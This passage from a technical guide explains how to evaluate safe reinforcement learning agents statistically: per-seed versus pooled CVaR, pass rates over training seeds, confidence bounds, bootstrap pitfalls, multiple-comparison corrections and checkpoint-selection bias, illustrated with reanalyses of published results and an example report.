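The spread between seeds may also depend on the tail level α. In Yang and colleagues' SpyGame experiments, WCSAC's results varied more between five training runs when it trained against a smaller α, especially in the game with two-peaked costs. They ran each final policy for 10,000 episodes, so most of that variation probably came from training.

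Training a seed takes much more simulation than running a few episodes, so the best design depends on the cost of each. If training takes T steps and an episode takes H steps, the number of episodes per seed that minimises the error for a fixed total number of steps is

$$n^* = \frac{\sigma}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{T}{H}}.$$

With 1,000-step episodes and the values used in the table, this is about 110 episodes for one million training steps and about 350 for ten million. The common choice of 100 episodes is therefore reasonable for estimating an algorithm's average CVaR, but it is too few to judge whether a single policy with a CVaR near the budget satisfies it.

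The CVaR estimate from each policy is too low on average, and averaging over more seeds doesn't remove this bias. With 30 seeds and only 10 episodes each, the standard error in the example would be about 2.7, but the average estimate would also be 3 too low.

Second, the formula assumes that each policy is evaluated on its own episodes. When all policies share one list of layouts, only a longer list reduces the error from sampling layouts.

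### Three ways to summarise several seeds

An evaluator with results from several seeds can compute CVaR for each policy and average the values, combine all the episodes and compute one CVaR, or count how many policies meet the bound. These summaries can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data.

The pooled CVaR is never below the mean of the per-seed CVaRs when every seed has the same number of episodes. To prove this, let g_s(η) be the Rockafellar–Uryasev objective for seed s. The objective for the combined episodes is the average of these S functions, so

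$$\mathrm{CVaR}^{\text{pooled}}_\alpha = \min_\eta \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} g_s(\eta)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\min_\eta g_s(\eta) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}^{(s)}.$$

The argument for starting states also applies to seeds. The two sides are equal if a single η minimises every g_s, for example when all the policies have the same VaR.

The table shows three invented sets of ten policies, with 100 episodes each, d = 25 and α = 0.1.

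| Ten policies | Mean of per-seed CVaRs | Pooled CVaR | Seeds that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine always cost 0, one always costs 200 | 20 | 200 | 9 of 10 |
| Each costs 200 in 10 episodes and 0 in the other 90 | 200 | 200 | 0 of 10 |
| Five always cost 24; five cost 240 in one episode and 0 in the other 99 | 24 | 34.8 | 10 of 10 |

In the first row, nine policies are safe in every episode and one exceeds the budget in every episode. Neither figure describes this well. The mean of the per-seed CVaRs is within the budget, while the pooled CVaR is eight times the budget because the worst tenth of the 1,000 episodes are exactly the 100 episodes of the unsafe policy.

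The first two rows have identical pooled data, with 100 episodes at a cost of 200 and 900 at a cost of 0. Pooling therefore makes an algorithm that usually produces a zero-cost policy look the same as one whose policies all violate the CVaR bound.

In the third row, every policy meets the bound but the pooled CVaR does not. The pooled tail combines the five highest-cost episodes from one group with 95 episodes from the other. A pooled failure therefore doesn't prove that any individual policy violates the bound.

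The pooled CVaR describes the tail risk for someone who trains a new policy for every episode and never tests it. In practice, people use one policy repeatedly, so they experience the tail of that policy rather than that of the mixture.

When each seed has the same number of episodes, the pooled violation rate is always the average of the per-seed rates. In the first row it is 10%, which satisfies the chance constraint at α = 0.1, even though one of the ten policies exceeds the cost limit in every episode.

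### Pooled results for WCSAC

Yang and colleagues pooled episodes across seeds to evaluate WCSAC on three Safety Gym navigation tasks. They trained each agent with ten seeds, ran each final policy for 100 episodes, and averaged the costs of the 500 highest-cost episodes out of the 1,000 to get CVaR at α = 0.5. Their table doesn't include per-seed values or the spread between seeds.

Yang and colleagues report that only the version that learns the quantiles of cost and trains at α = 0.5 meets the CVaR limit on all three tasks. On PointGoal1, its pooled CVaR is 22.60 and its mean cost is 20.80, with a limit of 25. By the inequality above, the average of the ten per-seed CVaRs must also be within the limit, but it is less certain how many of the individual policies meet it.

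The worse half of the episodes averages 22.60 and all episodes together average 20.80, so the better half averages 19.00. Five of the ten policies could average 26.2 in the worse half of their episodes and have a cost of 19 in the rest, while the other five have a cost of 19 in every episode. Pooling these policies would give exactly the published mean and CVaR, but half of them would have a CVaR above 25. If the published figures are exact, at most five policies could have a CVaR above 25.

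The same calculation allows up to six failing seeds on CarButton1, and up to eight on StaticEnv, a simpler task with one hazard and a limit of 8. The true numbers may well be zero. A column giving the number of passing seeds would have shown them.

### Failing seeds behind an acceptable average

Tangri and Calliess provide that column for 30 seeds per method. They test a chance constraint with α = 0.02 on three tasks: EcoAnt, a version of PointGoal1, and IcyLake, a four-by-four grid in which each visit to an icy tile costs 1. A seed passes if its violation rate is at most 2%. The table gives selected results, with the standard error of the mean over seeds.

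| Task | Method | Mean violation rate | Seeds that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% ± 0.0 | 100% |
| EcoAnt | CPO | 3.0% ± 0.0 | 0% |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% ± 0.1 | 87% |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% ± 0.1 | 87% |
| PointGoal | CPPO | 4.5% ± 1.0 | 47% |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% ± 0.7 | 87% |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% ± 0.2 | 53% |

Tangri and Calliess's own agent, Canary, constrains the Cantelli limit. CVaR-CPO is a variant of CPO that constrains CVaR, and CPPO adds a CVaR penalty to PPO. The CPO agent here constrains the violation probability directly.

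On IcyLake, CVaR-CPO's mean violation rate equals the 2% limit, but only 16 of the 30 runs are within the limit. This is roughly what one should expect when an algorithm targets the limit itself, because random variation then puts about half the runs on each side.

CPPO on PointGoal shows the opposite pattern, with 14 of its 30 runs passing even though its mean violation rate is more than twice the limit. A few very bad runs, or a moderate number of bad ones, raise the mean without changing whether the other runs pass.

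The pass rate also doesn't measure how far failing seeds exceed the limit. Canary passes on 26 of 30 seeds on both PointGoal and IcyLake, but the standard error of its violation rate is seven times as large on IcyLake. With a mean of 1.6%, a standard error of 0.7%, and 26 runs at or below 2%, at least one of the four failing runs on IcyLake must have had a violation rate of about 9% or more. The failing runs on PointGoal must have been closer to the limit.

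Canary had the best or joint-best pass rate on every task, but eight of its 90 runs exceeded the limit. Tangri and Calliess describe it as the only method that reliably satisfies the constraint on every task, although CVaR-CPO matched its pass rate on PointGoal with a higher average return (6.4 against 4.0).

These pass rates also describe training runs, not frozen policies, because each seed's violation rate is an average over the second half of training. For CVaR-CPO on IcyLake, the violation rate had a standard deviation of about 0.75 percentage points within a run and about 1.1 points between runs. A run that averages slightly under 2% could easily end with a policy that violates the constraint.

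OQ-SAC on Walker2d gives a similar result for CVaR, measured with frozen policies. The average CVaR over five policies is 10.7, but one policy is at 28.3, so the other four average 6.3. The overall mean is therefore not representative of either the one policy or the other four.

A published mean and standard deviation sometimes show that a seed failed, even when the paper doesn't list each seed's result. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) study agents that learn from a fixed dataset without interacting with the environment. They train three seeds per method, run each policy for 20 episodes and divide the mean cost by a limit of 5, so a value of at most 1 counts as safe.

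The proposed method has a normalised cost of 0.68 ± 1.18 on the DroneRun task and is classified as safe. The sample standard deviation of three non-negative numbers with mean m is at most √3 × m, with equality only when two of the numbers are zero. Since √3 × 0.68 = 1.18, two of the three policies must have had essentially no cost, and the third must have cost about 2.04 times the limit.

CPQ, a competing method, has a normalised cost of 1.11 ± 1.92 on the BallCircle task. The standard deviation is again about √3 times the mean, so two of its policies had no cost and the third had a cost of about 3.3 times the limit. Chemingui and colleagues count this result as unsafe. In both cases two of three seeds passed, and the verdicts differ only because the third seed exceeded the limit by different amounts.

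The paper describes its method as the only one that consistently satisfies the constraint on all eight main tasks. This is true of the averages, but some trained policies violate the constraint. The evaluation also uses only 20 episodes per policy, fewer than the minimum of 29 for a chance constraint at α = 0.1.

### How much a few passing seeds establish

If an algorithm produces a passing policy with probability p, the chance that S independent seeds all pass is p^S. When all S seeds pass, the exact 95% lower confidence bound on p is 0.05^(1/S), the value of p that makes this chance 5%. This is the Clopper–Pearson method used earlier for episodes, applied to seeds.

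| Seeds, all passing | Lower bound on the pass rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |

The evaluations discussed here usually use three seeds, and an algorithm that fails more often than it succeeds could still pass on all three. Establishing a pass rate of at least 90% takes 29 seeds without a failure, the same as the number of violation-free episodes needed to establish a violation rate of at most 10%.

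On Walker2d, OQ-SAC passed with four of five seeds, which gives a lower bound of 34% on its pass rate. SAC-Lagrangian passed with all three of its seeds, which gives almost the same bound. Under Tetteh and Fleming's rule that every seed must pass, OQ-SAC is unsafe and SAC-Lagrangian is safe, but their data do not show that SAC-Lagrangian passes more often. If they had run only three of OQ-SAC's five seeds, chosen at random, they would have had a 40% chance of missing the failing one.

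Requiring every seed to pass also penalises researchers who run more seeds. An algorithm with a true pass rate of 80% has a 51% chance of passing on all seeds if three are run, but only a 33% chance if five are run. A lower confidence bound on the pass rate avoids this problem because additional passing seeds raise it.

Even 30 seeds leave considerable uncertainty. CVaR-CPO passed on IcyLake with 16 of 30 seeds, which gives a two-sided 95% interval for the pass rate of about 34% to 72%. For 26 passes, the interval is about 69% to 96%. Tangri and Calliess were able to run 30 seeds partly because they rewrote the tasks to run entirely on a graphics processor. They used 500 seeds in a separate experiment on IcyLake.

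These bounds treat each seed's result as known, but an evaluator estimates it from a limited number of episodes. If a seed passes whenever its CVaR estimate is within the budget, some seeds will pass even though their true CVaR is over it. The invented policy with a CVaR of 27 passes 41% of the time with 100 episodes, so an algorithm that always produced such policies would appear to have a 41% pass rate when its true rate was zero.

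A stricter rule avoids this. Suppose a seed passes only if its 95% upper confidence bound is within the budget, and suppose the bound has its stated coverage. If a fraction q of trained policies truly meet the bound, the probability p of a pass is at most q + 0.05(1 − q), which gives

$$q \ \ge\ \frac{p-0.05}{0.95}.$$

For three, five and ten passing seeds, the lower bounds on the share of compliant policies are then 34%, 53% and 73%, only slightly below the figures in the table. However, many compliant policies will be undecided unless the evaluator runs enough episodes for each one, so far fewer seeds can pass under this rule than actually comply.

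### Bootstrapping over seeds

A pass rate doesn't show how large each seed's CVaR is. An evaluator can instead compute a confidence interval for the average CVaR with the percentile bootstrap, repeatedly drawing S of the trained seeds with replacement and averaging their CVaR estimates.

The interval includes the error from sampling a finite number of episodes, because that error is already part of each seed's estimate. For the pooled CVaR, the evaluator must draw whole seeds and combine all the episodes from those seeds.

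Resampling individual episodes from the pooled data is a serious mistake because it treats 1,000 episodes from ten policies as if they came from 1,000 different policies. If nine policies always cost 0 and one always costs 200, resampling episodes gives a 95% interval of roughly 164 to 200 for the pooled CVaR. Resampling seeds gives 0 to 200, because 35% of the resamples leave out the bad policy. This interval is much less informative, but it correctly reflects that only one bad policy has been observed.

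A two-level bootstrap draws seeds, then draws n episodes with replacement from each chosen seed. This counts the episode noise twice, because the differences between seeds already include it. Each resampled CVaR is also slightly too low on average, for the reason given earlier for bootstrapping episodes. With five seeds, 100 episodes each and the earlier values of τ and σ², the true standard error of the average is 4.7. The seed-level bootstrap gives about 4.2 on average, and the two-level bootstrap gives about 4.5.

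Both versions are unreliable with few seeds. With three seeds, a resample has a 1 in 27 chance (about 3.7%) of containing only the lowest value, and the same chance of containing only the highest. Both chances exceed 2.5%, so the nominal 95% interval runs from the lowest value to the highest. If the per-seed values are symmetrically distributed, that interval contains their true mean only 75% of the time.

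With five seeds, the bootstrap has only 126 distinct resamples. It also underestimates the standard error by about 11% on average and doesn't account for the uncertainty in that estimate. For normally distributed values, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value about 85% of the time with five seeds and about 90% with ten.

A t-interval widens the margin to allow for the small number of seeds, and it works well when the values are roughly normal. For OQ-SAC on Walker2d, the standard error of the average is 11.3/√5 ≈ 5.1, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is 10.7 + 2.13 × 5.1 ≈ 21.5. This supports the claim that the algorithm's average CVaR on this task is below 25, even though one of the five policies has an estimate above 25. CVaR values across seeds are often skewed, with many near zero and a few very high, which makes the t-interval less reliable.

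Neither the bootstrap interval nor the t-interval can account for a kind of training failure that doesn't appear among the evaluated seeds. Suppose that one training run in ten produces a policy that always costs 200, and the rest produce policies that always cost 0. The algorithm's average CVaR is then 20. In 59% of evaluations with five seeds, all five policies cost 0, and both intervals shrink to the single value 0. The exact lower bound on the pass rate is still 55%, which correctly allows for the failures that the five seeds missed.

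## Comparing methods and reporting the verdict

A typical results table gives each method's estimated cost and leaves the reader to compare it with the budget. To check a safety claim, a reader also needs the interval around the estimate, the policy's return, how the evaluator chose the policy, and the number of comparisons behind the highlighted results.

### Three verdicts

For a CVaR bound, the evaluator computes a one-sided 95% lower bound and a one-sided 95% upper bound on the policy's CVaR, by one of the methods described earlier. The verdict follows from where the budget d falls:

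- satisfied, if the upper bound is at most d
- violated, if the lower bound is above d
- undecided, if d lies between them

The same rule works for a chance constraint, with the violation probability in place of CVaR and α in place of d. A policy either meets the constraint or breaks it, so only one kind of wrong verdict is possible for each policy. Each kind has at most a 5% chance, so the evaluator does not have to split the 5% between the two tests. Together, the two confidence bounds form a 90% interval. Applying the rule to a two-sided 95% interval is stricter, with a 2.5% error on each side.

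For the invented sample of 100 episodes, the bounds are 17.3 and 28.7, so the verdict is undecided for a budget of 25. Undecided verdicts are common. If the true CVaR is 23 and the standard error is 3.5, the chance of one is about 84% under a normal approximation.

A report should name the method that produced its verdict. For example, a policy that incurs no cost in 100 episodes satisfies a CVaR bound of 25 under the normal approximation, but the verdict is undecided under the binomial bound.

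### What bold type marks

Papers often put the best results in bold, which readers can easily mistake for a verdict. Three recent papers each use bold differently.

In Tetteh and Fleming's main table, a bold CVaR marks a method that passes on every seed. This rule does not account for sampling error. Suppose a method always produces policies with a true CVaR of 23, like the first invented policy. Each estimate from 100 episodes falls within the budget about 76% of the time, so all three seeds pass only 44% of the time, and the method usually isn't bolded even though it complies. A method whose policies all have a true CVaR of 27 is bolded about 7% of the time.

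Liu and colleagues put the two best means and the two smallest standard deviations in bold for each measure separately. On HalfCheetah, the SAC-Lagrangian agent's reward of 3,321.7 is in bold even though its mean cost of 195.3 is nearly eight times the limit.

*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) bolds any method that no other method beats on both return and CVaR. On its version of PointGoal1, where the limit is 0.65 per step, the bolded methods include CPO, which has the highest return but a CVaR of 1.695, and WCSAC, which has the lowest CVaR but a return of −0.01.

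### Return beside the tail

WCSAC's result on that task shows why a tail cost means little without the return. Its CVaR of 0.006 is far below the limit, but the other six methods earned returns between 10 and 25. Hou and colleagues used their own implementation of WCSAC and caution that its results apply only to their setup.

Reporting the share of episodes within budget alongside the average return in those episodes helps to distinguish a safe, competent policy from an inactive one. Chemingui and colleagues report both for PointGoal1, calling them "tail feasibility" and "feasible return". The last column of the table is their product, which equals the average return over all episodes if those over budget count as zero.

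| Method | Episodes within budget | Return in those episodes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 25.8% | 19.21 | 5.0 |
| Sauté | 56.3% | 14.26 | 8.0 |
| Simmer | 85.8% | 12.33 | 10.6 |
| SteinGate | 98.7% | 9.77 | 9.6 |
| EVO | 98.8% | 3.68 | 3.6 |

Sauté and Simmer add safety information to the state the agent observes, and Simmer also changes the safety budget gradually during training. CPO has the highest return within budget, but it stays within budget in only about a quarter of episodes. Simmer has the highest product of these two figures, but 14% of its episodes exceed the budget, more than the 10% that a chance constraint at α = 0.1 allows. The product is a useful summary, but it can't replace the two figures.

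These figures cover the last fifth of training, so they describe a series of policies. An evaluator can compute the same two figures for a frozen policy from its saved episodes. CVaR is still needed to measure how far the other episodes exceed the budget.

Tetteh and Fleming compare tail costs at "held return", that is, between policies with similar returns on the same task. They set no universal tolerance because reward scales differ between tasks. For a single task, the evaluator can choose a minimum return before testing, such as 60% of an unconstrained agent's return.

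### Comparing two policies

If one policy's verdict is "satisfied" and another's is "undecided", the first is not necessarily safer. Their CVaRs could be 23 and 24, with upper bounds on opposite sides of the budget. Showing that one policy has a lower tail cost requires a confidence interval for the difference.

When both policies run on the same layouts, the evaluator can use the pairing directly. With A_i and B_i for their costs on layout i, compute

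$$h_i=\frac{(A_i-\widehat{\mathrm{VaR}}_A)^+-(B_i-\widehat{\mathrm{VaR}}_B)^+}{\alpha}.$$

The standard error of the difference in CVaR is the standard deviation of the h_i divided by √n. A bootstrap should resample layouts, keeping each layout's two costs together.

The two invented policies have CVaRs of 23 and 27. Detecting this difference of 4 with 80% power in a one-sided 5% test takes about 1,530 episodes per policy if the policies run on separate layouts. If they share layouts and their excesses over VaR have a correlation of 0.5, about 820 episodes per policy are enough. *DC-Ada* (2026) uses the same method to compare versions of a robot controller, and notes that it reduces both false acceptances and false rejections when the outcomes are positively correlated.

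Pairing also helps with violation counts. Suppose two policies run on the same 100 layouts. Both exceed the budget on six, only the first does on nine, and only the second does on two. Only the 11 layouts where they disagree help show which policy is safer. If the policies were equally safe, either one would be equally likely to be the violator on each of these layouts, and the probability that the first would be the violator on nine or more is 3.3%. Fisher's exact test, which ignores the pairing and compares 15 violations with eight, gives about 9%.

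To compare training algorithms, the evaluator needs the difference between their averages over training seeds. Giving both algorithms the same seeds may not reduce the variance of this difference. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), a study of a simulated economy, reports a reduction only when outcomes from the same seed are positively correlated. Two algorithms may quickly diverge even if they start from the same random numbers. With five seeds per algorithm, a paired t-test has 4 degrees of freedom instead of the unpaired test's 8, so its interval is wider if the correlation is zero.

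If running episodes takes a lot of time or money, sequential tests can reduce the number needed. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces a test that adapts the number of trials to the difficulty of the comparison. The test compares success rates, so an evaluator could use it by counting each within-budget episode as a success. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to other measures.

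A difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter, so the evaluator should also set a minimum difference in advance. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a study of automatically designed reward signals, registered its comparisons and required both a significant test result and a mean gap of at least 0.05. One comparison had a gap of 0.055 but failed the significance test, so the paper did not count it as a success.

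### Many verdicts at once

Suppose a paper tests five methods on eight tasks, giving 40 verdicts, each with a 5% error rate. If every policy is very slightly over the limit, two will pass by luck on average. If the verdicts are also independent, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%. Two passes are therefore no evidence that any method works, but 30 passes could not plausibly be luck.

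*AdaStop* (2023), a procedure for comparing deep reinforcement learning agents, controls the family-wise error, which is the probability of at least one false rejection among all the tests. The simplest method is Bonferroni's correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. For 40 verdicts, each test gets an error of 0.125%. This has a substantial price:

- At α = 0.1, the smallest sample that can establish the chance constraint rises from 29 violation-free episodes to 64.
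- With 100 episodes, the policy may exceed the budget once instead of four times.
- The normal upper bound on CVaR lies 3.02 standard errors above the estimate instead of 1.645, so it needs about 3.4 times as many episodes for the same margin.

Holm's method is never less powerful than Bonferroni. It sorts the tests by p-value, here the probability that a policy just over the limit would produce a result at least as favourable. The smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/40, the next at most 0.05/39, and so on until one fails. For simultaneous intervals from fewer than 100 samples, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Šidák correction, which gives 0.128% per test here, almost the same as Bonferroni's 0.125%.

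The count must include tasks as well as methods. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, found that the intervals failed more often when it divided the error by the number of algorithms alone, especially in small samples, so it divided by the number of algorithms times the number of environments.

A claim that a method satisfies the bound on all eight tasks needs no correction for multiple tests. If the claim is false, at least one task has a violating policy, and that policy passes its test at most 5% of the time. But the claim is hard to establish, because eight independent tests with 80% power all pass only 17% of the time. A claim that the method satisfies the bound on three particular tasks does need the correction, because researchers choose those tasks after seeing the results. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning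 Algorithms* (2019) advises researchers to fix the criterion for a conclusion before they run any test.

### The BCPPO evaluation

Hou and colleagues' study illustrates these issues, and they acknowledge its limitations. Their agent, BCPPO, adds a penalty to PPO-Lagrangian when separately trained cost critics give different estimates for an action. They trained seven methods on five tasks with five seeds each, for a total of 175 runs of about one million steps each. They used an artificial cost averaged over the steps of an episode, so their cost limits are not comparable with the usual budget of 25.

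In 13 of the 30 comparisons between BCPPO and another method on a task, BCPPO has at least as high a mean return and at least as low a mean CVaR, and is strictly better on at least one. In the other 17, one method has the higher return and the other has the lower CVaR, so no method beats BCPPO on both measures on any task. This is a modest claim, because the same is true of four of the seven methods on PointGoal1, including the inactive WCSAC.

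The 95% intervals from resampling the seeds favour BCPPO on both measures in only three of the 30 comparisons: against FOCOPS and WCSAC on PointPush1, and against WCSAC on Ant. Both WCSAC comparisons use the version whose results Hou and colleagues decline to generalise. In the FOCOPS comparison, BCPPO's return is only 0.72.

The intervals are not corrected for multiple comparisons. Five seeds per method are too few for a one-sided Mann–Whitney rank test to pass a Bonferroni correction for 30 comparisons, which requires a p-value of at most 0.17%. Even when every seed of one method beats every seed of the other, the p-value is 1/252, or 0.40%. With six seeds per method, it could be as low as 1/924, or 0.11%.

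Each policy ran for 20 episodes. The paper measures CVaR at α = 0.05, so the estimate is the cost of the single worst episode. For the first invented policy, that estimate would average 25.4, with a standard deviation of about 10, whereas the true CVaR is 28.5. Even with no violations in 20 episodes, the upper bound on the violation probability would be 13.9%.

Hou and colleagues found that 18 of the 175 policies met the mean limit while their estimated CVaR exceeded it. One over-limit episode is enough for this, so the count does not establish 18 violations. At least one of these policies belongs to BCPPO itself. For S non-negative values with mean m and sample standard deviation s, the largest value is at least

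$$m+\frac{(S-1)s^2}{S\,m}.$$

The largest of several nonnegative values is at least the sum of their squares divided by their sum. On PointGoal1, BCPPO's CVaR is 0.173 ± 0.361 over five seeds, so at least one policy has a CVaR estimate of 0.77 or more, above the limit of 0.65. BCPPO's mean cost is 0.123 ± 0.254, so no single policy has a mean cost above 0.58.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

Training usually saves many checkpoints, and an evaluator may want to keep the safest. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that several software libraries choose a policy using rules of thumb that researchers have rarely studied for reliability, while many others return the final policy.

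Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true CVaR of 23, and an evaluator estimates each one independently with a standard error of 3.5. The lowest of ten normally distributed estimates is on average 1.54 standard errors below the true value, so the checkpoint with the lowest estimate appears to have a CVaR of about 17.6 on average, which is 5.4 cost units too low. If all ten had the second invented policy's CVaR of 27, with a standard error of 5.2, the lowest estimate would average 19, well within the budget even though every checkpoint exceeds it.

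Testing all the checkpoints on the same list of layouts reduces this bias because it correlates their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the bias falls from 5.4 to 3.8. Real differences between checkpoints also reduce it. If the true CVaRs have a standard deviation of 3.5, equal to the standard error, the winner is truly 3.8 units safer than the average checkpoint and looks another 3.8 units safer. Selection therefore finds a safer checkpoint, but the evaluator can't use the winning estimate as a measurement of its CVaR.

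The remedy is to test the chosen checkpoint on fresh episodes. *For SALE* (2023) selects checkpoints by their minimum performance over a few training episodes and keeps the test episodes separate. If running extra episodes is impractical, the evaluator can choose the checkpoint on half of the layouts and measure it on the other half. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses such a split to measure "same-item optimism", the extra gain that appears only on the items used for selection.

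The bias from picking the best checkpoint does not cancel when two methods are compared. With a standard error of 3.5, the best of 20 checkpoints looks 6.5 units too safe and the best of five looks 4.1 units too safe, which gives the method with more checkpoints a 2.4-unit advantage. In language-model training, *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) found that reporting the best checkpoint instead of one at a fixed point in training added 1.98 points to the baselines and 1.71 to its own methods.

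### A model report

The following report concerns an invented method, M, on PointGoal1. The evaluators fixed the first four items before testing.

1. The budget is 25 and the tail level is α = 0.1. The evaluators test a chance constraint and a CVaR bound, each at one-sided 95% confidence. A policy needs a mean return of at least 15 to count as usable.
2. They trained M with five seeds for ten million steps each and include every run. They test the final checkpoint with its mean action and frozen observation scaling.
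3. Each policy runs for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps in Safety-Gymnasium 1.0.0, with environment seeds 50000 to 50999. These seeds played no part in training or tuning.
4. The chance verdict uses the exact binomial bound. The CVaR verdict uses the normal interval, which misses the true value slightly more often than its stated 5%.

| Seed | Return | Return within budget | Episodes over budget | CVaR | 95% lower and upper bounds | Chance constraint | CVaR bound |
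|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.4 | 21.5 | 6 | 14.0 | 12.6, 15.4 | satisfied | satisfied |
| 2 | 23.0 | 23.2 | 14 | 18.0 | 16.4, 19.6 | satisfied | satisfied |
| 3 | 24.6 | 24.8 | 33 | 24.0 | 22.0, 26.0 | satisfied | undecided |
| 4 | 25.1 | 25.8 | 128 | 50.0 | 45.5, 54.5 | violated | violated |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 2.1 | 1.0, 3.2 | satisfied | satisfied |

Three of the five policies satisfy the CVaR bound, but one of them, from seed 5, earns almost no return. The other two are both safe and usable, which gives a 95% lower bound of 7.6% on the rate at which M produces such policies. The policy from seed 3 would need about 4,200 episodes before its upper bound typically reached the budget. Without an assumption about the tail, every "satisfied" verdict on CVaR would become "undecided", because 1,000 episodes are too few.

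The average CVaR over the five seeds is 21.6, with a standard deviation of 17.8. The one-sided upper bound from a t-interval is 38.6, which is above the limit of 25, so the verdict on the algorithm's average is undecided. A conventional table would show only 21.6 ± 17.8, perhaps in bold because the average is below 25, and readers would not see that one policy violates the limit and another is inactive.

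The evaluators should also release a file with one row per episode, giving the method, training seed, checkpoint, environment seed, cost, return, length and reason for ending. For 40 method–task pairs with five seeds and 1,000 episodes per seed, this is a small file of 200,000 rows. Readers could then change α or the budget, count the passing seeds and pair episodes from two methods by layout, none of which is possible from a mean and standard deviation. Hou and colleagues released their final episode records with the scripts that produce their tables. Tetteh and Fleming promise code, launch scripts and saved configurations, but the raw episode costs would let readers directly test their borderline Walker2d policy.

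### Checking someone else's table

1. Check that the cost column gives the undiscounted total for complete episodes.
2. Multiply the tail level by the number of episodes per policy. If the result is below about ten, the CVaR estimate depends on a handful of episodes. For a chance constraint at α = 0.1, check that each policy ran for at least 29 episodes.
3. Check whether the number after "±" describes episodes, training seeds or both, and whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error.
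4. Read the caption to learn what bold type means, then apply the three-verdict rule to the interval, if there is one.
5. Compare the return with that of an unconstrained agent and of a robot that stands still.
6. Look for the number of passing seeds. If the table has only a mean and standard deviation, use the formula for the largest value to see whether a seed must have failed.
7. Find out who chose the checkpoint, the budget and the tail level, and whether they did so before seeing the test episodes.
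8. Count the verdicts and comparisons, including those for tasks that the abstract omits, and multiply by the error rate to see how many false results to expect.
9. For a claim that one method is safer, look for an interval on the difference and check whether the methods ran on the same layouts.
10. If the authors released episode costs, recompute one cell of the table from them.
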